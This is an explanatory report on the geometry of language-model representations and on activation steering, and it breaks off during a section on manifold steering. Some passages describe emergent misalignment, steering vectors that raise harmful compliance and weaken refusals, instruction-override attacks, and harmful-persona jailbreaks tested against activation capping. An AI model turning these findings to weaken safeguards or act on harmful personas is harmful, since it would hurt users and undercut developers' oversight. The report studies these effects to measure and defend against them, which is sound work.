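# Does understanding the geometry of neural representations give control over training?

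## How representations are described geometrically, and what counts as control

A neural network is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, the network makes predictions, a formula called the loss measures the error, and an algorithm repeatedly shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss. Nobody specifies the intermediate steps the network should compute, so interpretability research tries to work them out afterwards. Many of its findings are geometric. For example, a concept such as politeness may lie along a direction in the space of numbers the network computes internally, and the months of the year may lie on a circle.

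Someone who can locate a concept inside a network might also be able to control how further training changes it. That would improve on the usual practice of choosing examples, training on them and checking the result. Whether this is possible depends partly on what the geometric descriptions mean, which is less settled than the pictures make it seem.

### Activations and concept directions

Most of this research concerns language models, which predict the next piece of a text. The model splits the text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each one. In GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, the list has 4,096 entries. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, revises the vector layer by layer, and each revision is an addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*,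 write it in essentially this form:

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h(l) is the vector after layer l. The term a(l) comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and m(l) comes from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Researchers call the running total the residual stream, and they call its value at one layer and one token an activation. Because layers only add to the stream, what one layer adds stays available to later layers until something cancels it. A researcher can also add a vector, which the later layers will then process with the rest of the stream.

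A list of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so we can ask where the points for polite sentences lie. The simplest method is the difference of means, which subtracts the average activation for sentences without a concept, such as politeness, from the average for sentences with it.

Suppose activations had only two entries. Two polite sentences give (4, 1) and (6, 3), and two curt ones give (0, 1) and (2, −3). The polite mean is (5, 2) and the curt mean is (1, −1), so the difference is (4, 3). Dividing by its length, 5, gives the unit direction (0.8, 0.6). If a new sentence produces the activation (3, 2), its projection onto this direction is 3 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.6 = 3.6. The polite mean projects to 5.2 and the curt mean to 0.2. The midpoint between them is 2.7, so the new sentence is classified as mildly polite.

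The same arithmetic can edit an activation as well as read it. Adding (4, 3) to a curt activation moves it by the distance between the two means. Subtracting 3.6 × (0.8, 0.6) from the new point leaves (0.12, −0.16), which has no component along the direction. A large share of the attempts at control elaborate on these two edits.

Another way to find a direction is to train a linear probe, a small classifier or regression that learns one weight per entry of the activation. Those weights form the direction. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, includes examples of probes that separate true statements from false ones and probes that recover places and dates. A probe uses anything that helps it predict, so its direction can mix in other concepts. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) gives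 the example of a text collection in which French passages are disproportionately about men. A probe trained to detect French in that collection could also pick up maleness, and class means taken from the same passages would have the same problem. Comparing pairs that differ only in the concept, such as "king" and "queen" for gender, avoids this, but such pairs are much harder to write for something like honesty.

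Unlike the previous two methods, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't need someone to name the concept first. It is an auxiliary network that approximates an activation x as D · ReLU(E · x), where E and D are learned matrices and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Its training penalises both reconstruction error and the number of non-zero entries in ReLU(E · x), so that each activation is approximated using only a few of D's thousands or millions of columns. Each column is a candidate concept direction, or feature, and researchers label it by looking at the texts that activate it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) includes a well-known example, a feature in the model Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Amplifying this feature made the model write about the bridge.

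### The linear representation hypothesis and superposition

All these methods rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent concepts as directions. Park and colleagues found that the phrase is used for three different claims. It can mean that the differences "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man" point the same way, that a linear probe can measure the concept, or that adding a vector can change the concept while leaving other concepts alone. They proved that these claims are equivalent under suitable conditions. In their theorem about intervention, adding the right vector raises the probability of the target concept without changing the probability of any concept that can vary independently of it. If that held at every layer of real models, steering without side effects would be nearly solved.

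Lee and colleagues point out that the proof covers only the last layer, just before the model converts its vector into word probabilities, whereas the measured effects of steering sentiment and toxicity are largest in the middle layers.

Park and colleagues also show that multiplying the first entry of every last-layer vector by ten, and dividing the first entry of every word vector by ten, changes the angles between concept directions without changing any predictions. Training therefore doesn't guarantee that two concepts are independent when their directions form an ordinary right angle. They propose a different way of measuring angles, estimated from the spread of the model's word vectors, that makes independent concepts perpendicular, but they have no principle for choosing among the many measures that would do this. A method designed to keep a change "orthogonal" to some protected direction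 has the same problem, at least in principle.

The strong version of the hypothesis claims that every feature is a direction, which a counterexample can refute. The weak version claims only that some features are directions, and Lee and colleagues doubt that it should be called a hypothesis, since it would be hard to falsify. In their view, a claim of linearity has a definite meaning only for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset. Their best illustration is a small network trained on the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to tell black pieces from white ones reached 62 to 75% accuracy, but probes for "my piece" against "your piece" reached 99%. The network did represent the board linearly, but by whose piece was on each square rather than by colour, which the researchers had not thought of at first. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise concludes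 that the hypothesis is "not one hypothesis but a family", whose members differ in which representations they treat as the same.

If concepts are directions, a space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 perpendicular ones, and a language model surely handles more concepts than that. The proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network uses directions that are only nearly perpendicular and tolerates some interference between them. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using networks small enough to inspect completely. They trained one to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them. When all the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the others. When each was active only rarely, it stored more than two, in directions that were not all perpendicular.

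In an idealised case, five feature directions are spread evenly round a circle, 72 degrees apart. A feature with value 1 then produces false readings of about 0.31 on each of its two neighbours and −0.81 on the two further round. A small negative offset followed by a ReLU turns all four into zero. This works as long as few features are active together, so it matters how rarely each feature is active. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) gives a mathematical account in which the number of storable features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even if later layers are restricted to reading them out linearly.

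Superposition makes a model harder to edit, because a push along one direction is also a small push along many others. Researchers disagree about how far real language models work this way, and Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear what would carry over from their toy networks.

### Circles, helices and what a model does with them

The clearest counterexamples to the strong hypothesis came from SAEs. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) reasoned in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that if a concept needs two dimensions, an SAE will cover it with many similar dictionary columns. They grouped the columns of SAEs for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B by similarity and looked at the space each group spanned. In some groups the days of the week lay on a circle in calendar order, and in others the months did. These circles lie in a flat, low-dimensional subspace, so they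 are "linear" in a loose sense, but no single direction captures them. A representation manifold is a low-dimensional shape like these, often curved, on which the values of a concept lie.

To test whether the models use the circle, the team used activation patching, which means replacing activations in one run with ones copied from another run or constructed, and seeing how the answer changes. They gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts of the form "Two days from Monday is", moved the activation at the weekday to another day's place on the circle, and replaced everything else in that activation with its average. In the early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with the other day's. Both models did fairly well without patching, with Llama correctly answering 143 of 144 month questions and 29 of 49 weekday questions. GPT-2 also has the circles, but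 it correctly answered only 10 of the month questions and 8 of the weekday questions.

Representations of numbers have a more elaborate shape. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the activation for a number with a straight line plus four circles, on which numbers repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps. A line combined with a circle makes a helix. In GPT-J, patching in only the fitted helix for a number raised the model's score for the right answer by 7.2, compared with 8.3 for the real activation. A general-purpose compression with the same number of dimensions raised it by 6.1, and a polynomial curve by 3.1. The helix also worked better than the compression for subtraction and odd-or-even questions, but worse for integer division, multiplying by 1.5 and a simple equation.

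This shape is useful because it turns addition into rotation. On the circle with period 10, each unit is a turn of 36 degrees, so 7 sits at 252 degrees and 5 at 180. Together they make 432 degrees, which is a full circle plus 72 degrees, the position of 2, the last digit of 12. The circle with period 2 tracks whether a number is odd or even, and the one with period 100 gives its rough size. A network can do this without computing the angles themselves, since cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b uses only products and sums of coordinates already in the activation. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that all three models they studied add this way. They found components that take in the helices for a and b and others that read from the helix for the sum, but they could not isolate the step that combines the first two helices into the third.

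*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B works out "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 with the same mechanism it uses for plain sums, then converting 14 to February. The model does represent the months as a circle, but it doesn't get the answer by turning that circle through six places. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activations from a month question into an unrelated sum, the model tended to output 14, or sometimes 114, and never a month. The addition depends on 28 neurons in one layer, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP, and disabling them cut accuracy on plain sums from 95% to 24%.

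This does not contradict the earlier patching result outright, because Engels and colleagues edited the circle where the model reads in the day or month, while Feucht and colleagues studied where it does the addition. The circle seems to represent the input. Someone who knew only about the circle and tried to retrain the model's calendar arithmetic by reshaping it would have been working on the wrong part of the computation.

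The months probably form a circle because of patterns in the training text. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, observe that how often two months appear near each other depends mostly on how far apart they are in the year. They prove that a simple word-embedding model, which learns only these co-occurrences, will place the months on a closed loop, and the loops they measured in such models and in large language models match the prediction. The circle remained even after they removed every sentence that mentions two months together, because many other seasonal words carry the same information. The circle can therefore come from the data whether or not any computation needs it, and it would be hard to remove by filtering because so many words contribute to it.

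Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show in *Convergent Evolution* that a pattern in a network's representations doesn't guarantee that a linear probe can recover the matching information. They trained a transformer and an LSTM (an older, recurrent kind of network) on the same text and checked whether their representations of numbers had a pattern that repeats every ten numbers. Both did, and the pattern was stronger in the LSTM. But a linear probe for a number's last digit scored 85 on the transformer and only at chance on the LSTM, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. In the LSTM, numbers with the same last digit differed so much in other ways that the groups overlapped. The repeating pattern also appears in a simple count of how often each number occurs in the text, with no network involved.

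A good linear fit can also mislead, because the underlying representation may be curved. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to break a line in fixed-width text, which requires tracking the number of characters since the last break. The model represents this count along a twisting curve through six dimensions, yet a linear probe predicts the count almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.985 out of 1. The probe succeeds because the curve keeps advancing, so its projection onto a straight line still tracks the count closely.

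The stretches between the known points may also be meaningless. Engels and colleagues had noticed that "very early on Monday" moves the activation slightly towards Sunday, as if the weekday circle were continuous. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found the same drift in Llama-3.1-8B, but it was at most 6 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push in a direction that leaves the circle changed it by one to two hours. They interpret the circle as seven separate states that happen to be arranged in a ring. Weekdays are discrete, so a concept like colour might behave differently.

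### What training changes

So far, this section has described models that have already been trained. A language model gets most of its abilities from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a much smaller dataset, chosen to teach a skill, a style or a set of rules. Fine-tuning works by the same mechanism as pretraining and can ordinarily change any weight in the network.

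LoRA (low-rank adaptation) reduces the number of parameters trained during fine-tuning by leaving the original weights fixed and training a small addition to them. For example, a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has about 16.8 million entries. LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices to it. If one has 8 columns and the other has 8 rows, they have 65,536 entries in total. The addition can affect only a few directions in the space of activations, which makes LoRA convenient to study geometrically.

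In preference training, people or another model mark which of two answers is better. Training then makes answers like the preferred one more likely, either directly or through a separate model that learns to predict the marks. The marks don't include the reason for the choice, so if the better answers also tend to be longer or more flattering, the model may learn to write longer or more flattering answers.

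A model can learn more than its data spell out. Emergent misalignment is a troubling example, in which fine-tuning on a narrow flawed task leads to broadly harmful behaviour. A model trained only to give bad financial advice may also give harmful answers on unrelated topics. *Capsule Lens* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2026) tracks how the region a concept occupies shifts during training, and mentions misalignment from improper fine-tuning as a reason to look inside the process.

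### From description to control

A geometric finding can support claims of very different strength. The weakest is a description that a pattern exists, such as GPT-2's weekday circle or the LSTM's repeating number patterns. A claim of causal involvement is stronger, because it requires that editing the pattern changes behaviour in the expected way. Gurnee and colleagues showed this when they replaced the average activation for a count of 42 characters with the average for another count, and Claude 3.5 Haiku changed where it broke the line. A claim of control over training goes further and requires that someone can use the geometry to choose what a model will learn. None of the evidence about circles and helices above tests this, since those experiments edited or measured models without using the shape to guide their training.

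In this report, control means a change that was specified in advance, holds on unseen inputs and leaves other behaviour largely intact. Many impressive-looking results do not meet this definition, and five tests help to distinguish them from those that do.

The effect has to appear on held-out inputs, which were not used to find the direction or train the model, because with thousands of dimensions available, some direction will separate almost any small set of examples. Feucht and colleagues passed a demanding form of this test by fitting probes on plain addition and then using them to steer answers about months, weekdays and hours. They had to make the edit ten times larger, which suggests that the probes had not captured everything the model relies on.

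Side effects need to be measured separately, because changing one behaviour can easily damage others. When Gurnee and colleagues deleted the character-count subspace, predictions got much worse where the next token was a line break and hardly changed elsewhere. Few concepts are likely to be this easy to separate from the rest of a model's behaviour, and for a trait such as honesty it is unclear which other behaviours to measure.

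A geometric method should also outperform a simpler one, such as a prompt, a filtered dataset or ordinary fine-tuning. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), a model trained towards an idealised helix for character counts had a line-breaking error of 7.3 characters, compared with 4.6 for one trained on the task with ordinary LoRA.

Control also requires that a change persist through later training, because developers fine-tune models repeatedly and anyone can retrain a model whose weights are public. If a removed trait returns after a few hundred steps of harmless training, it was suppressed rather than unlearned, and that difference matters a lot for safety. Researchers check persistence less often than the other criteria, perhaps because it requires a second round of training after the first has already produced a good result.

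The last test is whether the researchers predicted the outcome before they saw it. An intervention has many settings, such as the layer, strength and direction, and a search through enough of them will usually find something that works and a geometric explanation that fits it. A prediction is informative because it can fail. For example, if position on the weekday circle had represented time continuously, moving halfway from Wednesday to Thursday should have made the model's Wednesday train leave later, but it did not.

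## Adding a direction to a model's activations

Activation steering is the most direct way to use a concept direction. It changes a model's behaviour by editing its activations while it runs, usually by adding the direction to them, without changing the weights. The effect ends when the editing stops, so steering alone can't show that geometry gives control over what a model learns. But it does test whether a direction found by comparing examples also changes behaviour as expected on new inputs without much damage elsewhere, which many training methods assume.

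### How the edit works

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied a widely used recipe called contrastive activation addition. Suppose the behaviour is honesty and the question is "Is the sky often blue?" The researcher makes two copies of the prompt, one ending in the honest answer "Yes" and one in the dishonest answer "No". The model processes both, and the researcher records the activation at the answer token in one chosen layer. Subtracting the second activation from the first gives one difference. Averaging the differences over a few hundred questions gives the steering vector v, which is the same as the difference of means. When the model later answers a new question, the researcher replaces the activation h in that layer with

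h + αv

where α sets the strength. In the earlier politeness example v was (4, 3), so α = 0.5 would add (2, 1.5), and a negative α would push towards curtness.

The method doesn't specify which layer to edit or how strongly to steer, so researchers mostly choose both by trial and error. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) tested several strengths at different layers of the 80-layer Llama-3.3-70B. They picked the setting that brought out the desired trait most strongly while keeping at least 90% of the model's normal coherence. The best layer was around the 26th for honesty and the 29th for compassion.

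### Steering as a shift in log-odds

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) offers some theory about what α does. It describes steering as a change in the probability p that the model assigns to a concept. It expresses p as log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which is 0 when p is one half, negative below that and positive above it.

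Their argument assumes the linear representation hypothesis, so that a logistic classifier can read the concept off the activation. Such a classifier computes log-odds as a linear function of the activation. Adding αv raises the amount of one direction by α, so it should raise the log-odds by a fixed multiple of α, whatever the input was. Examples of the behaviour in the prompt also raise the log-odds, with diminishing returns. Together, in slightly simplified notation:

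log-odds of the concept = b + aα + γNᵖ

Here b is the model's starting tendency, a is its sensitivity to the steering vector, and N is the number of examples in the prompt. The constants γ and p describe how fast the effect of the examples accumulates, with p below 1. In Bayesian terms, steering changes the prior and the examples supply evidence.

Suppose b is −4, a is 2 and the prompt contains no examples. The probability of the behaviour is then about 2% without steering, 12% at α = 1, 50% at α = 2 and 88% at α = 3. Equal increases in α change the probability by different amounts, so a model that steering has barely affected may change sharply when α is increased further.

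Bigelow and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with yes-or-no questions about five personas, including psychopathy and moral nihilism. For each persona, they fitted the formula's constants on some steering strengths and predicted the model's answers at others, with a correlation of 0.98 between predictions and answers. The formula also predicted how many examples it would take before the model favored the persona's answers, with a correlation of 0.97.

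The formula can predict the effect of steering, but only within limits. Its constants are estimated from the model's behaviour under steering, so the model has to be steered before any prediction is possible. The pattern held only up to moderate steering strengths, and steering usually worked in just one layer or a few. In some models, such as phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect at all. The formula also describes averages over many questions. Steering can push individual answers the wrong way, which would not happen if the shift were the same for every input.

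### When steering pushes the wrong way

Braun and colleagues built steering vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama2-7B-Chat, using 250 training questions for each behaviour, and tested each vector on 500 new ones. Every question had two possible answers, one of which showed the behaviour. They measured the gap between the model's scores for the two answers, with and without steering, and counted steering as moving a question the wrong way if it made the model favour the desired answer less.

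Steering worked on average, but it moved the answer the wrong way on between 29% and 43% of the test questions, depending on which of seven kinds of training prompt had produced the vector. The share varied even more between behaviours, from 3% to 50%. For a behaviour at the upper end, steering is about as likely to move an individual answer the wrong way as the right way.

The seven kinds of prompt differed in whether they included an instruction, five worked examples or the answer itself. Vectors for the same behaviour often pointed in different directions depending on the prompts used. The cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones, ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Even so, the vectors performed about equally well and tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. This suggests that the failures come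 mainly from how the model represents a behaviour, and that better prompts won't fix them.

Two geometric measurements, both available before steering, predicted which behaviours steering would work for. One is how closely the differences from individual training pairs align with their average. For example, suppose the pairs for one behaviour give the differences (5, 0), (4, 3) and (4, −3). Their average is about (4.3, 0), and their cosines with it are 1, 0.8 and 0.8. A second behaviour gives (5, 0), (0, 5) and (−3, −4). These differences are just as long, but their average is only about (0.7, 0.3), and the cosines are 0.89, 0.45 and −0.89. Adding this average pushes the third prompt almost directly away from where it needed to go. The average is also short because the differences mostly cancel out.

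Braun (2025) measured this cancellation for the same model and behaviours in a master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. A typical individual difference was about twice as long as the steering vector for the most steerable behaviours, and more than four times as long for the least steerable. If all the differences had equal length, their average cosine with the steering vector would be about 0.5 and below 0.25 respectively, so even for the most steerable behaviours the differences are far from perfectly aligned.

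The other measurement is how well the two groups of activations separate along the steering vector. Braun divides the distance between their means by their typical spread. In the politeness example, the polite sentences project to 3.8 and 6.6 and the curt ones to 0.6 and −0.2. The means are 5 apart and the spread is about 1, which gives a value of about 4.9. Behaviours with higher values were easier to steer and had fewer answers that moved the wrong way. Between 9.5% and 22.5% of answers moved the wrong way in the six most steerable behaviours, compared with about half in the six least steerable.

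A developer can use these results to check the training activations and learn that a vector will probably fail, which is useful but has little to do with control. The evidence comes only from one older model and from multiple-choice questions. It is also unclear whether improving the measurements would improve the steering. Agreement between the differences seems to work as a diagnosis when comparing behaviours, but raising it for a given behaviour didn't help. Prompts with instructions produced much more consistent differences, so for most behaviours ten pairs were enough to fix the vector's direction almost completely, but the resulting vectors steered no better than the others.

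A classifier's success is an even weaker guide to whether steering will work. Braun fitted classifier directions to the activations, and these separated the two groups almost completely even for behaviours that steered badly. But he fitted them to 1,000 activations in 4,096 dimensions, so near-perfect separation was almost guaranteed. Braun thinks steering failed because a fixed shift along a straight line is too simple for some behaviours, which is one motive for steering along curves instead.

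### Steering compared with prompting

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares steering with simply asking the model for the desired behavior. The benchmark covers hundreds of concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model has to include a given concept in its answers to ordinary instructions. Another language model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether it includes the concept, whether it addresses the instruction and whether it is fluent. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so 2, 2 and 0 give a score of 0, while 2, 1 and 1 give 1.2. An answer that only rambles about the bridge scores badly. For each concept, the researchers choose the steering strength using five instructions and test it on five others.

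Prompting beat every steering method, and fine-tuning came second. The difference of means was among the best methods for detecting whether a text contained a concept, but it did very badly at steering.

One response was to train the vector specifically for steering. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, did this with pairs of answers to the same instruction, one with the concept and one without. Their method, RePS, learns a vector that makes the answer with the concept more likely when added to the model's activations. Removing the activations' component along that vector should make the other answer more likely. The model's weights stay fixed. The table gives AxBench scores, out of 2, for some of the Gemma models they tested.

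| Method | Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.486 | 1.547 |
| Vector trained with RePS | 0.756 | 0.892 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
| Vector trained to imitate example answers | 0.663 | 0.788 | 1.219 | 1.228 |
| Difference of means | 0.297 | 0.322 | – | – |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.177 | 0.191 | – | – |

Training the vector closed most of the gap with prompting on the smaller models, and on the smallest the RePS vector did slightly better than prompting. On the larger models, prompting still did clearly better. The large improvement over the difference of means came from optimising the vector to produce the desired output, which is closer to a very small fine-tuning run than to using a geometric finding.

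Steering worked better than prompting when users tried to override it. Wu, Yu and colleagues told models to avoid something, using either a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) or a steering vector, and then had the user ask the model to ignore its instructions. On Gemma-3-27B, the prompt scored 0.275 when placed before the user's message and 0.135 when placed after it, while the RePS vector scored 0.734. Larger models were easier to attack this way, presumably because they are better at following instructions, including the attacker's. Without an attack, prompting suppressed concepts better than steering did.

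Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, looked for the reason that prompts work so well. They gave a model the same answer text with and without a steering prompt and subtracted the activations, which shows what the prompt does to each token. For flattery in Llama-3.2-3B, the prompt changed some tokens strongly and barely touched others, whereas ordinary steering pushes every token equally. They therefore trained a small function to set the strength separately for each token, based on that token's activation:

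h + α · ReLU(w · h + c) · v

where w and c are learned. These edits outperformed earlier steering methods and compared favourably with prompting on AxBench and on personas. Here a study of activations did suggest a better intervention, which is what one would hope for from interpretability, although the method learns by copying a successful prompt.

Prompting is still hard to beat for making a model talk about a topic, but steering can now match or exceed it for some broader traits. In the most recent comparison, *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), a new method beat every other activation-based method in all 12 settings tested, with AxBench scores 0.36 to 0.47 higher than those of the difference of means. Prompting still came first on AxBench, but the new method beat it in all three models on tests of truthfulness, personality and emotion.

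AxBench may not settle the matter. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) objects that the benchmark's concepts come from sparse autoencoder features, which are often very specific, and that its instructions were not designed to test particular concepts. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes the poor result for sparse autoencoders, arguing that they can outperform simple baselines.

### The Assistant Axis

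Steering can also target a model's whole character. Developers train chatbots to play a helpful assistant, but users can talk them into other roles. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) searched the activations of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B for a direction that measures how far a model has moved from its usual role.

They wrote prompts for 275 roles, from consultant and engineer to ghost and leviathan, and had the models answer 240 questions in each role. They dropped answers that didn't fit the role and averaged the activations over the rest to get a vector for each role. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, gave a similar first direction in all three models. Reviewers and consultants were at one end, close to the default assistant, and bards and ghosts were at the other. They then defined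 the Assistant Axis more simply, as the average activation of the default assistant minus the average of the role vectors. In the middle layers, its cosine similarity with the first principal component was above 0.71.

Moving the models along this axis changed their behaviour. When Qwen was prompted to be an economist and steered away from the assistant end, it wrote that it had been born in São Paulo. When steered further, Llama and Gemma produced mystical, theatrical responses. Models also drifted along the axis without steering, mostly in conversations about emotional problems or the nature of AI, and very little when helping with code.

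To limit the drift, Lu and colleagues introduced activation capping. Unlike ordinary steering, it changes an activation only when its projection onto the axis falls below a threshold τ:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v has length 1 and ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection. If τ is 5 and the projection is 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2v and raises the projection to 5. If the projection is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. The team set τ at the 25th percentile of the projections they recorded across role-play and normal answers. They had to cap several layers at once to see useful effects, and chose 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

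The main test used 1,100 prompts that assign the model a harmful persona and then ask it for something harmful. Without capping, these attacks succeeded 65% to 89% of the time across the three models. Capping cut harmful responses by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama. The models' scores for following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence stayed about the same, and a few settings improved them slightly.

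This is among the better results for steering because the effect is large and the team properly checked for side effects. Still, after a 60% cut from those starting rates, roughly a quarter to a third of the attacks succeed. The team also chose the layers and threshold using these same scores, which probably makes the method look somewhat better than it is. The axis doesn't measure harmfulness, since a model playing a demon gave more harmful answers than one playing an angel, even though both roles are about equally far from the assistant. Capping works by keeping the model near a role that developers have already made safe, so it depends on that earlier training.

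### What steering damages

Capability tests matter because a large enough push moves an activation outside the range that later layers can use. Herbster and colleagues tested steering on models whose system prompts told them to hide a mistake or to be dismissive towards an upset user. Steering towards honesty or compassion largely restored the desired behaviour. But adding the same vector to every token's activations lowered the models' scores on three general benchmarks, even at the best setting. It also made the models repeat themselves in longer conversations, and compassion steering made their answers less coherent from turn to turn.

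The damage was smaller when the researchers edited only the tokens that seemed to need it. One method uses a classifier to place a boundary m between honest and dishonest activations. If a token's projection is below m, the method reflects it to the other side, so with m = 3 a projection of 1 becomes 5, and one of 2.9 becomes 3.1. Tokens above the boundary stay as they are. This method preserved general ability best. A second method, which moves every token below the boundary to the same target value, reduced Llama's general ability when steering it towards honesty. This happened because ordinary text unrelated to honesty also fell near or below the boundary, so the method kept editing it.

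Side effects outside the measured tasks are easy to miss. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) points out that AxBench checks for unintended effects only by measuring fluency and instruction following, and that other evaluations each cover a different part of the problem. A model could therefore pass AxBench's checks even if steering had made it less safe.

In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B to write insecure code, then gave the same coding requests to the original and fine-tuned models and averaged the differences between their activations. Adding this average to four middle layers of the original model, while it read the prompt and wrote the first few tokens, made it comply with some harmful requests unrelated to code. On StrongREJECT, a set of such requests, the original model gave coherent harmful answers 0%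 of the time, the fine-tuned model 19.8% and the steered model 23.3%. Fine-tuning Llama3.1-8B had almost no effect on this rate, which was 0.6%, but steering with the resulting vector raised it to 20.5%.

In a separate set of runs on the Qwen model, the rate of coherent harmful answers was 0.3% at a strength of α = 1, 37.4% at α = 2.5 and 0% at α = 5. At α = 5 the model had stopped producing intelligible text, and its average coherence score had fallen to about 4 out of 100. An evaluation that measured only the rate of harmful answers could therefore wrongly conclude that the model was safe again.

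The term "emergent misalignment" usually refers to harmful answers to innocent questions. These benchmarks ask for harmful content directly, so it is debatable whether the term applies, and part of the effect may be a loss of refusals. Vectors taken from a model fine-tuned on secure code had no comparable effect, so the effect isn't a general property of steering. But vectors without a harmful origin can still be dangerous. Cao and colleagues cite earlier studies in which random vectors weakened refusals, and in which vectors meant to enforce a harmless output format made models easier to jailbreak.

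The same kind of edit can also work against misalignment that came from training. Herbster and colleagues took a Llama model that someone had fine-tuned on risky financial advice, which had lowered its score on the honesty benchmark MASK from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering it with the honesty vector from the original model raised the score to 79.4% with one of their selective methods and 74.6% with the other, so the direction evidently still worked after the fine-tuning. The repair lasts only while the edit is running, and anyone who has the weights can run the model without it.

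## Following curved structure instead of a straight line

Ordinary steering moves every activation the same distance in the same direction. Braun suspected that this is too simple for some behaviours, and the circles and helices found in language models may be one reason. If the values of a concept lie on a curve, a straight step can leave the curve even when both its endpoints lie on it. Several methods from 2026 are designed to follow the curve instead.

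### Why a straight step can miss

Suppose the twelve months lie on a circle of radius 1, spaced 30 degrees apart, with January at (1, 0). May is then at 120 degrees, or (−0.5, 0.87), and March is midway along the arc at (0.5, 0.87). Moving halfway from January to May in a straight line leads to their average, (0.25, 0.43), which is in the same direction as March but only half as far from the centre. The midpoint between January and July is the centre, (0, 0), which is equally far from every month.

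Short steps along a straight line do much less harm. The midpoint between January and February is 0.97 of the radius from the centre, so the line and the arc nearly coincide there.

Leaving the circle could matter because later layers were trained only on activations that earlier layers produce. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that adding a random steering vector almost surely gives an activation that no prompt would produce. But this is also true of vectors too small to change an answer, so it can't by itself explain why steering causes damage. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes that a model handles an activation less reliably the further steering pushes it from the region where activations typically lie, whatever that region's shape. On this view, following a curve helps only if it keeps activations closer to that region than a straight line would.

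### Manifold steering

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They asked the model questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and similar questions about months, letters and ages.

To fit the curve, they recorded the activation at the last token in layer 28 and used principal component analysis to keep the 64 directions along which the activations varied most. They averaged the activations for all questions with the same answer, so "four days after Monday" and "two days after Wednesday" both contributed to the average for Friday. They then drew a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of joined cubic pieces, through the averages. They closed the curve into a loop for weekdays and months and left it open for letters and ages.

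The spline is a function s that turns a position u along the curve into an activation. As t goes from 0 to 1, the two kinds of steering follow these paths:

straight: (1 − t)h₀ + th₁

curved: s((1 − t)u₀ + tu₁)

The first averages the activations and the second averages the positions. In the months example, the position is the angle. January is at 0 degrees and May is at 120, so t = 0.5 gives 60 degrees, which s converts to March's activation, (0.5, 0.87).

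The team placed 50 points along each path, inserted each one into 16 questions and recorded the probability of every possible answer. On the curved path from Monday to Thursday, probability moved through Tuesday and Wednesday in order. On straight paths it jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and near the middle unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single day.

To measure this, they fitted a second curve through the model's average answers without steering. They then calculated how far each steered answer p was from the nearest point q on that curve, using the Bhattacharyya distance:

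d(p, q) = −log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)

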